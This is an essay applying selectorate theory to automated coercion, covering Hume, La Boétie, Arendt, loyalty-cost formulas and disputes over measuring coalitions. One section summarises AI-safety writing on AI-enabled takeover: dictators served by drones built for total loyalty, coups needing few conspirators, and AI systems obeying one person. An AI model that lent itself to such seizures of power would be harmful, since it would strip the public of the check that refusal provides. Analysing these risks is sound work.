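# How many loyal people a ruler needs when coercion is automated: selectorate theory, enforcers and informants

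## The question, and why rulers have needed many people

Selectorate theory, a branch of political science, explains what leaders do by the number of people whose support they need to stay in office. A leader who depends on a few dozen generals governs differently from one who depends on half the voters. Rulers also need police and soldiers to use force when ordered, and people to tell them what the rest of the population is doing. All of these people can refuse, do the job badly, or change sides, and the need to keep them willing has limited what governments could do to everyone else. Machines may now take over some of the watching and fighting, which raises the question of how many loyal people a ruler would still need, and how anyone outside the government could tell.

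### Why the few can govern the many

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), thought nothing more surprising in human affairs than the ease with which a few people govern many. Because they outnumber their governors, the governed always have force on their side, so Hume concluded that rulers depend on opinion alone. He applied this to despots and military regimes as well as free governments. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive unarmed subjects like cattle, but he had to lead his Mamluks (the soldier caste that served Egypt's sultans) or his Praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion".

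Hume claims only that rulers depend on the armed people they use to force others, since they cannot simply force those people too, and not that they need everybody's approval. His account of opinion also allows for a ruler who lacks most people's support. One kind of opinion is the belief that the present government is useful, and about as good as any other that people could easily set up instead. Hume says that this belief makes a government very secure when it prevails among the population at large, "or among those who have the force in their hands". The other kind is the belief that the rulers have a right to rule, which mostly comes from their having ruled for a long time, together with beliefs about who has a right to property.

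Hume ranks fear, hope of reward and personal affection as secondary sources of a ruler's power. A tyrant can personally hurt only people within reach. People a hundred miles away fear the tyrant only if they think others will carry out the tyrant's threats, so their fear presupposes an authority that something else has already established. Hope of reward also presupposes that authority, since nobody expects favours from a person who has no office from which to grant them.

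An essay from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, reverses this argument. It accepts that government rests on public opinion but argues that opinion itself rests on fear, and that no government could last a day without fear. This may well be right about ordinary subjects, but it is less convincing about the guards who frighten them. If the guards obey only because they fear other guards, we still have to explain why those others obey. One way to end this regress is that each guard may obey only because he expects the rest to obey. Hume's text allows for this, since he says that a tyrant's power rests on our opinion "or on the presumed opinion of others". Such a regime could survive for years without a single sincere supporter, but it could also collapse in an afternoon if the guards stopped expecting each other to obey. So we should count the people who cooperate, whatever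 they privately think.

Étienne de La Boétie, a French law student, had made the point more bluntly about two hundred years before Hume, in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* (written around 1550). He observed that a tyrant has two eyes, two hands and one body, like anyone else, and that the people lend him the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them. He concluded that subjects need not attack the tyrant, because he will fall like a statue without its pedestal once they stop supporting him. Harry Kurz stresses in the introduction to his 1942 translation that La Boétie was no rebel and meant something close to passive resistance, though French Protestants later printed the text as a call to revolt.

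Later in the same essay La Boétie gives what looks like a different answer. He says that guards and halberds are mostly for show, and that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them. He thinks a tyrant really depends on four or five people, perhaps six, who have his ear and share his plunder. Those six have six hundred who profit under them, the six hundred have six thousand whom they place in provincial government and finance, and below these come a hundred thousand and finally millions, each tied by some benefit to the tier above.

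The figures are rhetorical, since La Boétie counted nobody and described no particular country. The structure is still instructive, because it shows how one person can depend on millions while dealing with six. The essay therefore seems to give two numbers for how many people a tyrant needs. Six is the number he has to please in person, and the whole nation is the number whose refusal would certainly bring the tyranny down. Much of the confusion about automated rule comes from treating these two numbers as the same.

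### Arendt's exception

The political theorist Hannah Arendt seems to have been the first to ask clearly whether a machine could end this dependence. In her 1969 essay *Reflections on Violence*, she wrote that no government has ever rested on the means of violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler whose main instrument is torture needs a secret police and its net of informers. Only robot soldiers, she argued, could change this, because they would remove the human factor completely and might let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. The *Journal of International Affairs* published the essay, the *New York Review of Books* reprinted it that February, and Arendt kept the passage almost unchanged when she expanded the essay into the book *On Violence*.

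The claim depends on how Arendt uses the words "power" and "violence". Power is the ability of people to act together. It belongs to a group and lasts only while the group holds together. Violence relies on implements and, up to a point, doesn't need many people. Arendt thought the record of revolutions refuted the idea that whoever owns the most weapons must have the most power. She traced that idea to ordinary political talk, which confuses power with violence. States have always been so much better armed than crowds that better weapons make hardly any difference, yet governments fall when soldiers and police are no longer willing to use their weapons. In the Hungarian revolution of 1956, the arms changed hands within hours.

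Arendt also discusses the French crisis of May 1968. President de Gaulle, with students and then much of the country against him, left Paris to ask his generals in Germany for support. Arendt remarks that he need not have gone if commands had been enough. The notes to her first version list the concessions he made, as she understood them, including an amnesty for General Salan, who had been his enemy. She admits that little was known about the negotiations, so the details deserve some caution. Still, the head of a nuclear-armed state apparently had to bargain with a handful of officers.

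Arendt makes an exception for robot soldiers because they could not refuse orders, not because of their firepower. Jeffrey Champlin (2011), in *The Weakening of Power Through Violence*, rightly emphasizes this when he describes them as perfectly obedient. A tank is powerful, but it needs a crew, and the crew can refuse to leave barracks. By the same reasoning, an armed robot that waits for a human operator's approval is closer to the tank than to Arendt's push button, because the operator can still say no.

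The idea of robot soldiers was older than Arendt. American newspapers of the 1930s often wrote about them, as Gizmodo's *When Wars Are Fought With Robot Soldiers (1935)* recalls. Arendt's own source was a chapter by the British engineer M. W. Thring in *Unless Peace Comes*, a 1968 collection of forecasts about weapons. Thring predicted that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years", which was badly wrong. Vivek Thangam, who reviewed the collection for the US Army War College, notes that Thring also expected engineers to solve object recognition within a decade. But the missed date doesn't refute Arendt's argument, which was that rulers would no longer depend on many people if such machines came.

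The word "completely" is the weak point in Arendt's claim. Roger Berkowitz applied Arendt to drones in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), and noted that people have to build, program and maintain them, so no tyrant becomes fully independent. He added that programmers and electricians can justify their work to themselves far more easily than soldiers or secret agents can justify arresting and killing dissenters. Berkowitz offers no evidence for this, though it could be tested, and it seems plausible. If he is right, a thousand technicians are a weaker check on a ruler than a thousand riot police, and a headcount alone would not show the difference.

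Writers on artificial intelligence have since restated Arendt's worry. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) distinguishes two ways in which a security apparatus ties a government to its people. If the government antagonises the apparatus, or does too much harm to the part of the population that staffs it, the apparatus can overthrow the government or stand by while others do. Its members can also refuse particular orders, individually or as an organisation. Automation weakens both ties. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme case, a dictator whose police and army are drones and robots built for total loyalty. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) applies the same reasoning to seizing power, since a coup that once took many conspirators might take only a small group. These works give good reasons to expect the number of necessary people to fall, but working out how far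 it falls in a given state requires more exact terms.

### Whom to count

A ruler needs backing, force and information from other people, and usually gets each from different people. The *selectorate* is everyone with some say in who leads, and a leader's backers come from this group. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a tennis club that elects its chair, the selectorate is every member with a vote, and if a hundred members vote, the winning coalition is fifty-one of them. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's membership and the winning coalition a few dozen senior figures. Selectorate theory describes what happens when a leader can easily replace one backer with another.

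An *enforcer* is a person who carries out coercion for the state, such as a police officer, a soldier, a member of the secret police or a traffic officer who has your car towed. An *informant* is a person who secretly reports on others to the state without being on its regular staff, such as someone who tells the tax office about a neighbour's cash jobs. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, organised informants on a very large scale.

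The most important number here is the size of the *loyal coalition*, which is everyone whose continued cooperation the ruler cannot do without. It includes the winning coalition, plus any enforcers and operators (the people who run the machines) whose refusal would end the ruler's hold on power. If the tennis club's treasurer voted against the chair but is the only person with the password to the bank account, a chair who won with fifty-one votes needs fifty-two people. Most informants fall outside the loyal coalition because a ruler would barely notice losing any one of them, though losing all of them at once would be serious.

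### Workforce, loyal coalition and blocking group

Someone who says that a future dictator could rule with fifty people might be counting any of three groups: the workforce, or everyone who works for the coercive apparatus; the loyal coalition; or the *blocking group*, the smallest set of people whose joint refusal would stop the apparatus.

Suppose an apparatus has *n* interchangeable members and keeps working as long as at least *k* of them do their jobs. The workforce is *n*, and the ruler has to keep *k* of them loyal, no matter which. The blocking group, the smallest number whose refusal stops the apparatus, is *n* − *k* + 1, since that many refusals leave it one person short. As an invented example, if a capital has 10,000 riot police and the government needs 6,000 of them to hold the streets, then 6,000 must stay loyal, and 4,001 refusals would be enough to stop the government from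 holding the streets.

Suppose machines replace the riot police, and 50 operators run them. If any 5 operators can run the whole system, the ruler needs 5 loyal operators, and it takes 46 refusals to stop the machines. But if each of the 50 holds some piece that nobody else can supply, the ruler needs all 50, and a single refusal is enough. For a fixed workforce, the more loyal operators the ruler needs, the fewer refusals it takes to stop the machines. So a ruler who wants safety from refusal will want spare operators who can replace one another, while a constitution-maker who wants refusal to be effective will want the machines to require the separate consent of several people. These counts exclude the winning coalition, which the ruler also needs, though a general who is both a backer and an enforcer counts once.

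In practice, a blocking group can be tiny and turn up in an unexpected place. Arendt mentions a New York subway train whose doors failed. The staff asked the passengers to get out, and when they refused, the line stopped for four hours, delaying more than fifty thousand people. A graver case is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 classed an apparent American missile attack as a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats his decision as a kind of disobedience in a system built for protocol and speed. His superiors might have doubted the alarm without him, so we can't say that he alone prevented a war. But the warning that night passed through the judgment of one officer, who would not have counted among the Soviet leadership's key supporters.

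A blocking group's size matters, but so do how easily its members can coordinate and how carefully the ruler can choose them. Four thousand police officers have to act more or less together, and each has good reason to wait and see what the others do. One officer at a screen can decide alone, but the ruler can choose that officer with great care.

To estimate the loyal coalition a particular state's ruler needs, an analyst can start with the winning coalition, which is the best-studied part, and then ask which enforcers could end the ruler's hold by refusing to obey. Headcounts from past police states give a sense of how many enforcers and informants such systems employed when people did all the work. The analyst then has to allow for the obedience that citizens give without being forced, work out what the ruler needs to know and how much of it subjects hide, and judge how much of the informing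 and the fighting can really be done by machines. Before adding anything up, the analyst also has to consider the people on whom the machines depend, including whoever controls an AI system built to obey one person.

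## Why backers stay loyal: the selectorate model

The members of a winning coalition could remove their leader by deserting together, and a rival will often offer them good money to do it. Yet some leaders who preside over corruption, war and misery keep their backers for decades, while leaders who deliver peace and prosperity lose office. *The logic of political survival* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2003) tries to explain why. In its model, leaders want above all to stay in office and, after that, to control as much money as they can. Backers support whoever they expect to reward them best over the years. The belief in a ruler's right to rule that Hume described plays almost no part, so the model mainly explains loyalty that money and favours can buy.

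### Four groups, a budget and a rival

The model sorts a country's people into nested groups. The *N* residents include the *S* members of the selectorate, who include the *W* members of the winning coalition, whose support the leader needs, so *N* ≥ *S* ≥ *W*. In a hypothetical one-party state of 50 million people, the selectorate might be the 10 million party members and the winning coalition 100,000 of them, mostly officials and officers.

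Every year the leader raises revenue and decides how to spend it. *Private goods* go only to the coalition, and include state monopolies, access to shops that sell scarce imports, and permission to take bribes. *Public goods* benefit everyone, and include national defence, courts that protect property, and a free press. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) writes total spending as *pg* + *Wz*, where *g* is the amount of public goods, *p* is their price, *W* is the number of people in the coalition, and *z* is what each of them receives in private goods. Spending can't exceed revenue, which comes partly from taxes and partly from sources such as oil and foreign aid that need little work from citizens. Public goods help to pay for themselves, because healthy and well-informed people produce more and so pay more tax. The leader keeps whatever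 is left, for personal use or as a reserve against a crisis.

In each round, a challenger also proposes a coalition and a set of rewards. To win, he has to lure away enough of the leader's backers to leave her with fewer than *W*, and gather *W* supporters himself. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, compare this rule to a constructive vote of no confidence, in which a parliament can dismiss a government only by agreeing on its successor. They suspect that without the second requirement, a leader would take on spare backers so that a challenger would have to win over several at once. Palace plotters may well care more about removing the leader than about lining up a full coalition first, so real autocrats probably keep more than *W* backers.

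### Why a challenger's promises are worth less

A sitting leader's big advantage is that her backers know whether she is likely to keep them. In the model, every member of the selectorate has some *affinity* for each possible leader, such as friendship or shared ideology, that makes that leader attractive apart from the rewards. Leaders prefer backers with high affinity, who need smaller rewards to stay loyal. Everyone knows the affinities for the current leader, but the affinities for a challenger become known only after he takes power.

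This means the challenger can't commit to keeping the people who put him in office, and they can't commit to supporting him once they find out how well they get on with him. He can therefore offer one year in which he spends the whole treasury on his supporters, followed by an uncertain future. After that year he will choose the *W* people who suit him best, and each member of the selectorate has a *W*/*S* chance of being among them.

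The ratio *W*/*S* is the *loyalty norm*. In the invented one-party state it is 100,000 out of 10 million, or one in a hundred. Despite its name, a low loyalty norm goes with strong loyalty, because a backer who deserts will probably never get a place again.

### What loyalty costs

The full equations include both public and private goods. If we drop the public goods and count a backer's benefit as money received, one short formula gives the cost of loyalty. This simplified version and all the figures that follow from it are illustrations, not estimates for any real country.

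Let *R* be the yearly revenue, *M* the amount the leader spends on her coalition each year, and *d* the discount factor, which is what a dollar due next year is worth today. If *d* is 0.9, next year's dollar is worth 90 cents now, and a dollar due in two years is worth 81 cents.

A backer who stays gets *M*/*W* this year and every year after. Adding up the discounted payments gives

*M* / (*W*(1 − *d*)).

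A backer who deserts gets an equal share of the whole treasury this year, which is *R*/*W*. From next year the challenger is the incumbent and spends only *M* a year, as his predecessor did. The deserter has a chance of *W*/*S* of getting a share of *M*/*W*, so on average he can expect *M*/*S* a year. Starting next year, that stream is worth *dM* / (*S*(1 − *d*)) today. The backer stays if

*M* / (*W*(1 − *d*)) ≥ *R*/*W* + *dM* / (*S*(1 − *d*)).

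Multiplying both sides by *W*(1 − *d*) turns this into *M* ≥ *R*(1 − *d*) + *dMW*/*S*. A leader who wants to keep as much as possible pays just enough to make the two sides equal, which gives

*M* = *R*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *dW*/*S*).

In the one-party state, with *d* at 0.9, loyalty costs 10.1% of revenue (0.1/0.991). In a democracy with the same selectorate of 10 million and a coalition of 5 million, it costs 18.2% (0.1/0.55).

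Suppose revenue is $10 billion. Each of the 100,000 backers in the one-party state then gets about $10,090 a year. A challenger can offer each of them $100,000, but they will turn him down because in later years they could expect only about $101 a year from him on average. The 5 million backers in the democracy get $364 a year each and could get $2,000 from a challenger. Keeping them loyal takes a larger share of the leader's budget because they have an even chance of a place in the next coalition and so risk less by deserting.

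The discount factor matters even more than the loyalty norm. The table gives the share of revenue the leader must spend for three levels of patience.

| Coalition as a share of the selectorate | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 18.2% | 2.0% |

The more weight backers give to future years, the less a leader has to pay them now. This is because a challenger can outbid her only this year, while her advantage lies entirely in the years to come. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues remark on how far this result departs from theorists' usual expectation that patience helps people cooperate for their common good.

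Under this formula, the leader has to spend at least the fraction 1 − *d* of revenue however small the coalition becomes, because a challenger can always offer the whole treasury once. Cutting the coalition from 100,000 people to 50 would lower spending only from 10.1% of revenue to 10.0%, but each of the 50 would receive $20 million a year. If a ruler who already has a small coalition saves a lot of money by shrinking it further, the saving must come from public goods, which this version of the model leaves out.

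### Why a large coalition brings public goods

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use an example to explain how leaders choose between private and public goods. A leader has $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to every person in the country. If she needs 10 backers, she can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the money. If she needs 100 backers, she can give each only $10, and they will prefer the public good. At 50 backers, both options are worth $20 to each backer.

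A leader who can provide both private and public goods will spend on each until another dollar spent on either would benefit her backers equally. Giving every backer one more dollar of private goods costs her *W* dollars, where *W* is the size of her coalition, so private goods become more expensive as the coalition grows. The price of a road or an honest court doesn't rise with *W*, so a leader with many backers buys more roads and courts. People outside the coalition benefit even if she doesn't care about them, since she can't easily build a road that only her backers may use.

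A growing coalition also makes exclusion less painful. When most rewards are public, an excluded backer keeps most of what he had, and a larger coalition gives him a better chance of getting back in. Both effects weaken loyalty, so the leader has to spend more of her revenue to stay in power.

As a coalition grows, its existing members at first lose, because they share the private goods with more people. Past a certain size they gain from further growth, because the leader has to spend so much more to keep their support. In a worked example by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, for a country of 10,000 residents, the turning point is a coalition of 377. Below that size, backers who feel sure of their own places want a smaller coalition, as the leader does. Above it, the backers want a larger coalition, while the leader still wants a smaller one. The 2002 article uses this to explain how monarchies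 open up. King and courtiers both want a small court until it has grown beyond the turning point, and then the courtiers start pressing for a larger one.

### Why leaders want few backers and many replacements

The cost of loyalty rises with *W* and falls with *S*, so a leader who could design the constitution would choose a small coalition and a large selectorate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that the ideal system for a leader is an autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections. The vote gives almost everyone a tiny chance of joining the inner circle, and the rigging keeps the circle small. Under the model, dictators may hold elections they can't lose to remind their backers how many people could replace each of them, perhaps in addition to seeking legitimacy, the motive people often cite.

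Backers want a small selectorate because it gives them a better chance of a place in the next leader's coalition, so they prefer a monarchy or a democracy to an autocracy with millions of party members. People outside the coalition receive only public goods, so they want *W* to be large and *S* to be small.

The theory fits the broad facts about tenure. Autocrats last about twice as long in office as democratic leaders on average, and the gap is much wider for autocrats who survive their first year or so. A reviewer for the Independent Institute found the 2003 book's analysis persuasive but complained that the authors sometimes seemed to explain events after the fact instead of deducing them from the model. That worry is reasonable, because nobody directly observes *W*, so users of the theory have a lot of room to pick the value that fits.

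The results hold only while the winning coalition is no larger than about half the selectorate. Above that, the leader can survive without a winning coalition, because she only has to stop the challenger from forming one. If the rules require 67 supporters out of 100, she needs 34 loyal people, since the remaining 66 are one short. This is the blocking-group formula again, *S* − *W* + 1. A higher threshold therefore lets her rely on fewer people, and she would need only a few if replacing her required near-unanimity. The usual predictions also reverse, so a larger *W* means relatively fewer public goods and less spending by the leader.

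### When a successor doesn't choose at random

The ratio *W*/*S* appears in the formula because the model assumes that all possible orderings of the challenger's affinities are equally likely. The new leader in effect picks his coalition at random from the whole selectorate, so a general has the same chance of a place as a village schoolteacher who belongs to the party.

To see how much depends on this, let *q* be the chance that a present backer would also have a place under the challenger, whatever the size of the selectorate. The same steps as before give

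*M* = *R*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *dq*).

With the coalition still at 100,000, the selectorate at 10 million and *d* at 0.9, the leader spends 10.1% of revenue if *q* is one in a hundred, as before. If the backers have skills or contacts that give them an even chance of a place in any successor's coalition, she spends 18.2%, as much as in the democracy. If their chance is nine in ten, she spends 52.6%. If every possible successor would need exactly these people, *q* is 1 and she has to spend all the revenue. When only a few backers are irreplaceable, the leader can pay those few separately, which changes the calculation.

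A large selectorate lets a ruler pay backers less only if its members could do the backers' jobs. If a country has ten million voters but only, say, two hundred people who could command its air force, the relevant pool for the commander's post is those two hundred. An analyst who takes *S* from the electoral roll or the party's membership list will tend to overestimate how easily a ruler can replace particular people. The same caution would apply when estimating how replaceable the people who run complicated coercive machinery are.

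The leader can also benefit when coalition members aren't chosen at random. The 2002 article mentions that whole ethnic or religious groups may lean towards one leader. If a leader from a small minority fills her coalition with members of that minority, they may have almost no chance of a place under a rival from the majority. Their *q* then falls below *W*/*S*. This saves her very little money when *W*/*S* is already 1%, since she is already paying close to the minimum. It would save her far more in a junta, where *W*/*S* might be a half.

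### When backers can't trust the incumbent either

In the original model, a leader keeps the same backers for as long as she rules. That is hard to reconcile with Stalin's purges in the 1930s or Mao's in the Cultural Revolution. Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, collects many such cases, including the Derg, Ethiopia's ruling council in the 1970s, which had lost nearly all of its chief founders by the end of the decade. Some inner circles are stable, though. China's leader Hu Jintao, for example, left the party largely intact during his ten years in charge.

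Zeilberger therefore compares two extremes. In the first, as in the original model, backers are certain about the incumbent and uncertain about the challenger. In the second, they are equally uncertain about both, so the incumbent loses her entire advantage and has to match the challenger's best offer, which is the whole budget.

The article's example is a country of 10,000 people, all in the selectorate, with a winning coalition of 300. When backers trust the incumbent, she provides 352 units of public goods, gives each backer about 43 units of private goods, and keeps 20,780 units of revenue, roughly a fifth of the total. When backers trust her no more than the challenger, she provides 602 units of public goods and about 52 units of private goods per backer, and she keeps nothing. (The article lists a discount factor of 0.55 and a tax rate of 0.5, but its results require a discount factor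 of 0.5 and a tax rate of 0.55.) The effect of trust shrinks as the coalition grows, so it matters mainly in autocracies.

Real cases fall somewhere in between, as Zeilberger says, and the private-goods formula can cover the whole range. Let *p* be the chance that a present backer has a place under the incumbent in any later year, and *q* the chance under the challenger. Then

*M* = *R*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *d* + *d*(*p* − *q*)).

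The gap between *p* and *q* makes loyalty cheap. With *d* at 0.9 and *q* at one in a hundred, a leader whose backers are sure of their places spends 10.1% of revenue to keep them loyal. She spends 11.1% if they think they have a nine-in-ten chance of keeping their places, 18.5% if they think the chance is even, and 55.2% if they think it is one in ten. A little insecurity in the inner circle therefore adds little to a leader's spending, and only one who terrorises her own backers pays heavily for it.

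Insiders who survive a purge can therefore gain from it, because a leader nobody trusts has to pay her backers more. Zeilberger suggests that some insiders may permit purges or even try to destabilise their own ranks. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, however, argue that the coalition will on average oppose a purge that permanently shrinks it, because a backer who doesn't know where the leader ranks him risks losing far more than he stands to gain. The leader therefore has to carry it out by surprise. They give the example of Saddam Hussein, who called the leading figures of Iraq's government together on 22 July 1979, six days after he became president. He announced that he had uncovered a plot and named 68 conspirators one at a time, while armed guards removed those who wouldn't leave. Most observers think he made the plot up. The men still in the room cheered him, and the regime later executed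 22 of the accused.

The purges also expose a weakness in Zeilberger's prediction that backers who can't trust their leader force her to spend more. If so, public goods should have risen under Stalin or Uganda's Idi Amin, and Zeilberger concedes that they don't seem to have. One explanation in the article is that the rulers' rivals were too weak. This is probably a large part of the answer, since the calculation assumes a challenger who can take over the treasury and spend it, and a ruler who has killed every plausible challenger doesn't face one.

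Trust in the incumbent also changes with time. *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (Growth Lab, 2022), the transcript of a Harvard talk by Bueno de Mesquita, describes newer work in which leaders learn only gradually whom they can rely on. They reshuffle their coalitions to drop the people they distrust. Those who survive a reshuffle become surer of surviving the next one, so *p* rises and the leader can spend less to keep them loyal. In his data, leaders who have been in office longer spend less on their backers and on public goods. By this account, a new ruler has to please his backers most in his first years, when he also knows least about them.

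### What leaders do when they fear a revolt or a coup

Besides a rival who follows the existing rules, a leader may face a revolt by people outside the coalition or a coup by people inside it.

In the 2008 model, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add a revolutionary who promises democracy. Freedom of assembly and a free press make a revolt easier to organise, but people who already enjoy many public goods have less reason to join one. The danger is greatest for leaders with mid-sized coalitions, who allow people enough freedom to organise but provide too little to keep them content. In the worked example, these are leaders with between 39 and 662 backers. A leader in that range with fewer than about 494 backers cuts public goods until a revolt has no hope of succeeding, while one with more adds to them until people have no reason to revolt. Income from oil or foreign aid makes cutting more attractive,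 because it doesn't depend on productive citizens. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also examined data on 108 countries from 1972 to 1994. Where unrest was rising and the coalition was very small, extra oil or aid income worth 10% of GDP went with a fall of about a fifth of a standard deviation in an index of civil freedoms and openness five years later. They found no such effect where the coalition was large.

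Leaders can also change the size of their coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (2022) that a leader who mainly fears a revolt will widen the coalition, while one who mainly fears a coup will shrink it through a purge. Widening the coalition makes the leader answerable to more people and gives those people public goods to protect. A purge removes disloyal members and frees money for the rest. In the Harvard talk, Bueno de Mesquita named Jerry Rawlings of Ghana as the classic case of a ruler who widened his coalition to stay in power.

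Backers facing an uprising can defend the leader, let the rebels win and hope for a place in the new order, or depose the leader themselves first. After weeks of protest in 2019, insiders in Algeria and Sudan removed Abdelaziz Bouteflika and Omar al-Bashir. Illness can also turn backers against a leader, because a dying leader can't promise them years of payments. Robert Mugabe kept the loyalty of Zimbabwe's army and elite for 37 years while the economy collapsed, but they turned on him when his health failed and it looked as if his wife might succeed him.

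To test the argument, the 2022 study first estimated the yearly risk of a revolt, a coup or a change of leader in more than 160 countries, based on protests, the economy, existing institutions, and the leader's health and time in office. It then compared those risks with changes in coalition size, measured from 0 to 1, over roughly the next two years. An estimated coup risk ten percentage points higher went with a coalition about 0.04 smaller, while an estimated revolt risk ten points higher went with one about 0.014 larger. Coalitions in the middle of the scale changed the most. In the more flexible version of the analysis, the risk of coups and revolts had a consistent effect on coalition size, but actual coups and revolts did not. The study attributes this to leaders acting before a coup or revolt happens.

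The first step is weak, however, because the estimates explain less than a tenth of the variation in when coups and revolts happen, leaving aside fixed differences between countries. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expected this, since leaders will prevent predictable coups. They may be right, but a theory that predicts its own poor forecasts is hard to refute. Their measure of *W* also combines four expert ratings rather than counting people. The ratings cover how independent the election authorities are, how free opposition parties are, how hard it is to form a party, and whether power passes within a family, an army or a single party. A purge like Saddam Hussein's, which removed 68 people in one afternoon, could leave all four unchanged.

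## Measuring a winning coalition

In some democracies an analyst can work out the size of the winning coalition from the electoral rules. A discussion under *Building Blocks of Politics*, an overview of selectorate theory on the forum LessWrong, quotes the example of a parliament elected by first past the post. If there are only two parties, a prime minister needs half the legislators and each legislator needs half the votes in a district, so *W* is about a quarter of *S*. Most countries have no such simple rule, or nobody follows it, so researchers testing the theory worldwide need a substitute for a headcount.

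### A score from zero to one

*The Logic of Political Survival* measures the winning coalition indirectly, with an index built from existing ratings of political institutions, most of them from a dataset called Polity. *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid* (Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug, 2016) describes how the index works. A country gets one point if its government is not military, one if its chief executive comes to power by some route other than heredity or an unopposed election, one if people outside a closed circle can compete for the post, and one if its party system is fully competitive. The total divided by four is the winning coalition score, *W*. The selectorate score, *S*, depends only on how the country chooses its legislature, and can be 0, 0.5 or 1.

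The table applies these rules to three invented countries.

| | Absolute monarchy without a legislature | Civilian one-party state with an elected legislature | Established democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government is not military | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Executive not hereditary or unopposed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Post open to outsiders | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fully competitive parties | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *W* score | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
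| *S* score | 0 | 1 | 1 |

None of these scores is a share of the population. The one-party state gets 0.5 whether nine people or nine thousand decide who leads it, and the democracy gets 1 under any electoral system. The monarchy scores higher for its winning coalition than for its selectorate, which should be impossible because the coalition is by definition part of the selectorate. Bormann and colleagues found that *W* exceeded *S* in 1,513 of the 12,459 observations in the book's data. The ratio *W*/*S* is undefined when *S* is zero, so the book adjusts the formula. Even with this adjustment, the ratio exceeds 1 about 2,000 times.

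These scores don't belong in the formula for the cost of loyalty. They imply a loyalty norm of 0.5 for the one-party state, which, with *d* at 0.9, makes loyalty nearly twice as expensive as it would be with a real coalition of 1% of the party.

The book calls the measures "crude and primitive" but claims they are good enough to show whether politics broadly follows the theory. That claim is reasonable for comparisons between large groups of countries, but less safe for the selectorate. *W* and *W*/*S* have a correlation of 0.99 in the data, so the data can hardly be used to test whether a larger pool of replacements lets rulers pay backers less. The series behind *S* has also ended. *WinsetCreator*, a software tool that rebuilds the scores from newer data, replaces it with a six-level rating of how competitive legislative elections are, so two studies that both report *S* may be using different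 variables.

### Coalition size or democracy?

Most countries with high *W* scores are clearly democratic. The correlation between *W* and democracy is about 0.8, which led to the best-known dispute about the theory's evidence. The 2003 book claimed that *W* predicts public goods even after controlling for democracy, but Clarke and Stone (2008) showed in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that the book's method did not control for democracy at all.

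Suppose that an outcome *y*, such as government spending, depends on both coalition size and democracy *D*:

*y* = *a* + *bW* + *cD* + error.

Democracy partly goes along with *W*, so we can write *D* = *g* + *hW* + *r*, where *r* is the part of democracy that *W* doesn't account for. The book put *r* into its equations in place of *D*. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

*y* = (*a* + *cg*) + (*b* + *ch*)*W* + *cr* + error.

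The estimate for *W* is now *b* + *ch* instead of *b*. It includes everything that *W* shares with democracy, so it is the same estimate the researchers would get if they left democracy out.

The book treated national income in the same way, and the combined error could be large. It estimated that savings rose by 12.64 points from the lowest *W* score to the highest. Clarke and Stone calculated that the shared part of democracy had lowered this estimate by 7.82 and the shared part of income had raised it by 23.04. Removing both effects leaves −2.58, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same correction changed the estimate for government spending as a share of GDP from 2.32 to −4.47, so larger coalitions went with significantly lower spending, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

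When 70 results from the book's two central chapters were re-estimated, 28 were no longer statistically significant and 5 were significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. The book's estimate that people in the largest-coalition countries live almost 13.5 years longer than those in the smallest-coalition ones was more than four times too large. In a few cases, such as the number of doctors, the original method had made the theory look weaker than it should have.

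Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) replied in the same journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, which accepted the criticism of the method but not the critics' conclusion. They ran new tests that controlled for the elements of democracy other than *W*. In these tests, *W* had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and explained more of the variation than the other elements for 25 of them.

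The two sides disagree about what to hold constant. If large coalitions make democracies provide public goods, then controlling for an overall democracy score, as Clarke and Stone did, removes part of the effect the theory predicts. Controlling only for the other elements of democracy avoids this, but it attributes any effects of party competition to *W*, because party competition is one of the four items in the index. Clarke and Stone's strongest evidence may therefore be a test that didn't use the index. They took a measure of *W*/*S* from earlier work by the political scientist G. Bingham Powell and found 10 significant results against the theory, 17 insignificant ones, and 2 in its favour. A relationship that depends this much on the choice of measure can't support precise claims about any one country.

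Kennedy published a more general criticism of the indicators in 2009. Hanson and Gallagher (2012), in *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, cite it, along with Clarke and Stone's paper, as a reason to doubt the large statistical studies. They also point to a circularity in the theory, which counts political freedoms among the public goods that leaders with large coalitions provide, even though a coalition can hardly be large unless people already have political rights. The correlation between high *W* scores and civil liberties is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

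### The 2022 indicator

In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) replaced the old index with one built from the ratings of V-Dem, a project that asks country experts to score political institutions. Their 2022 study of coups and revolts also combined expert ratings of elections, parties and succession. Such ratings allow finer gradations than the old index's five steps.

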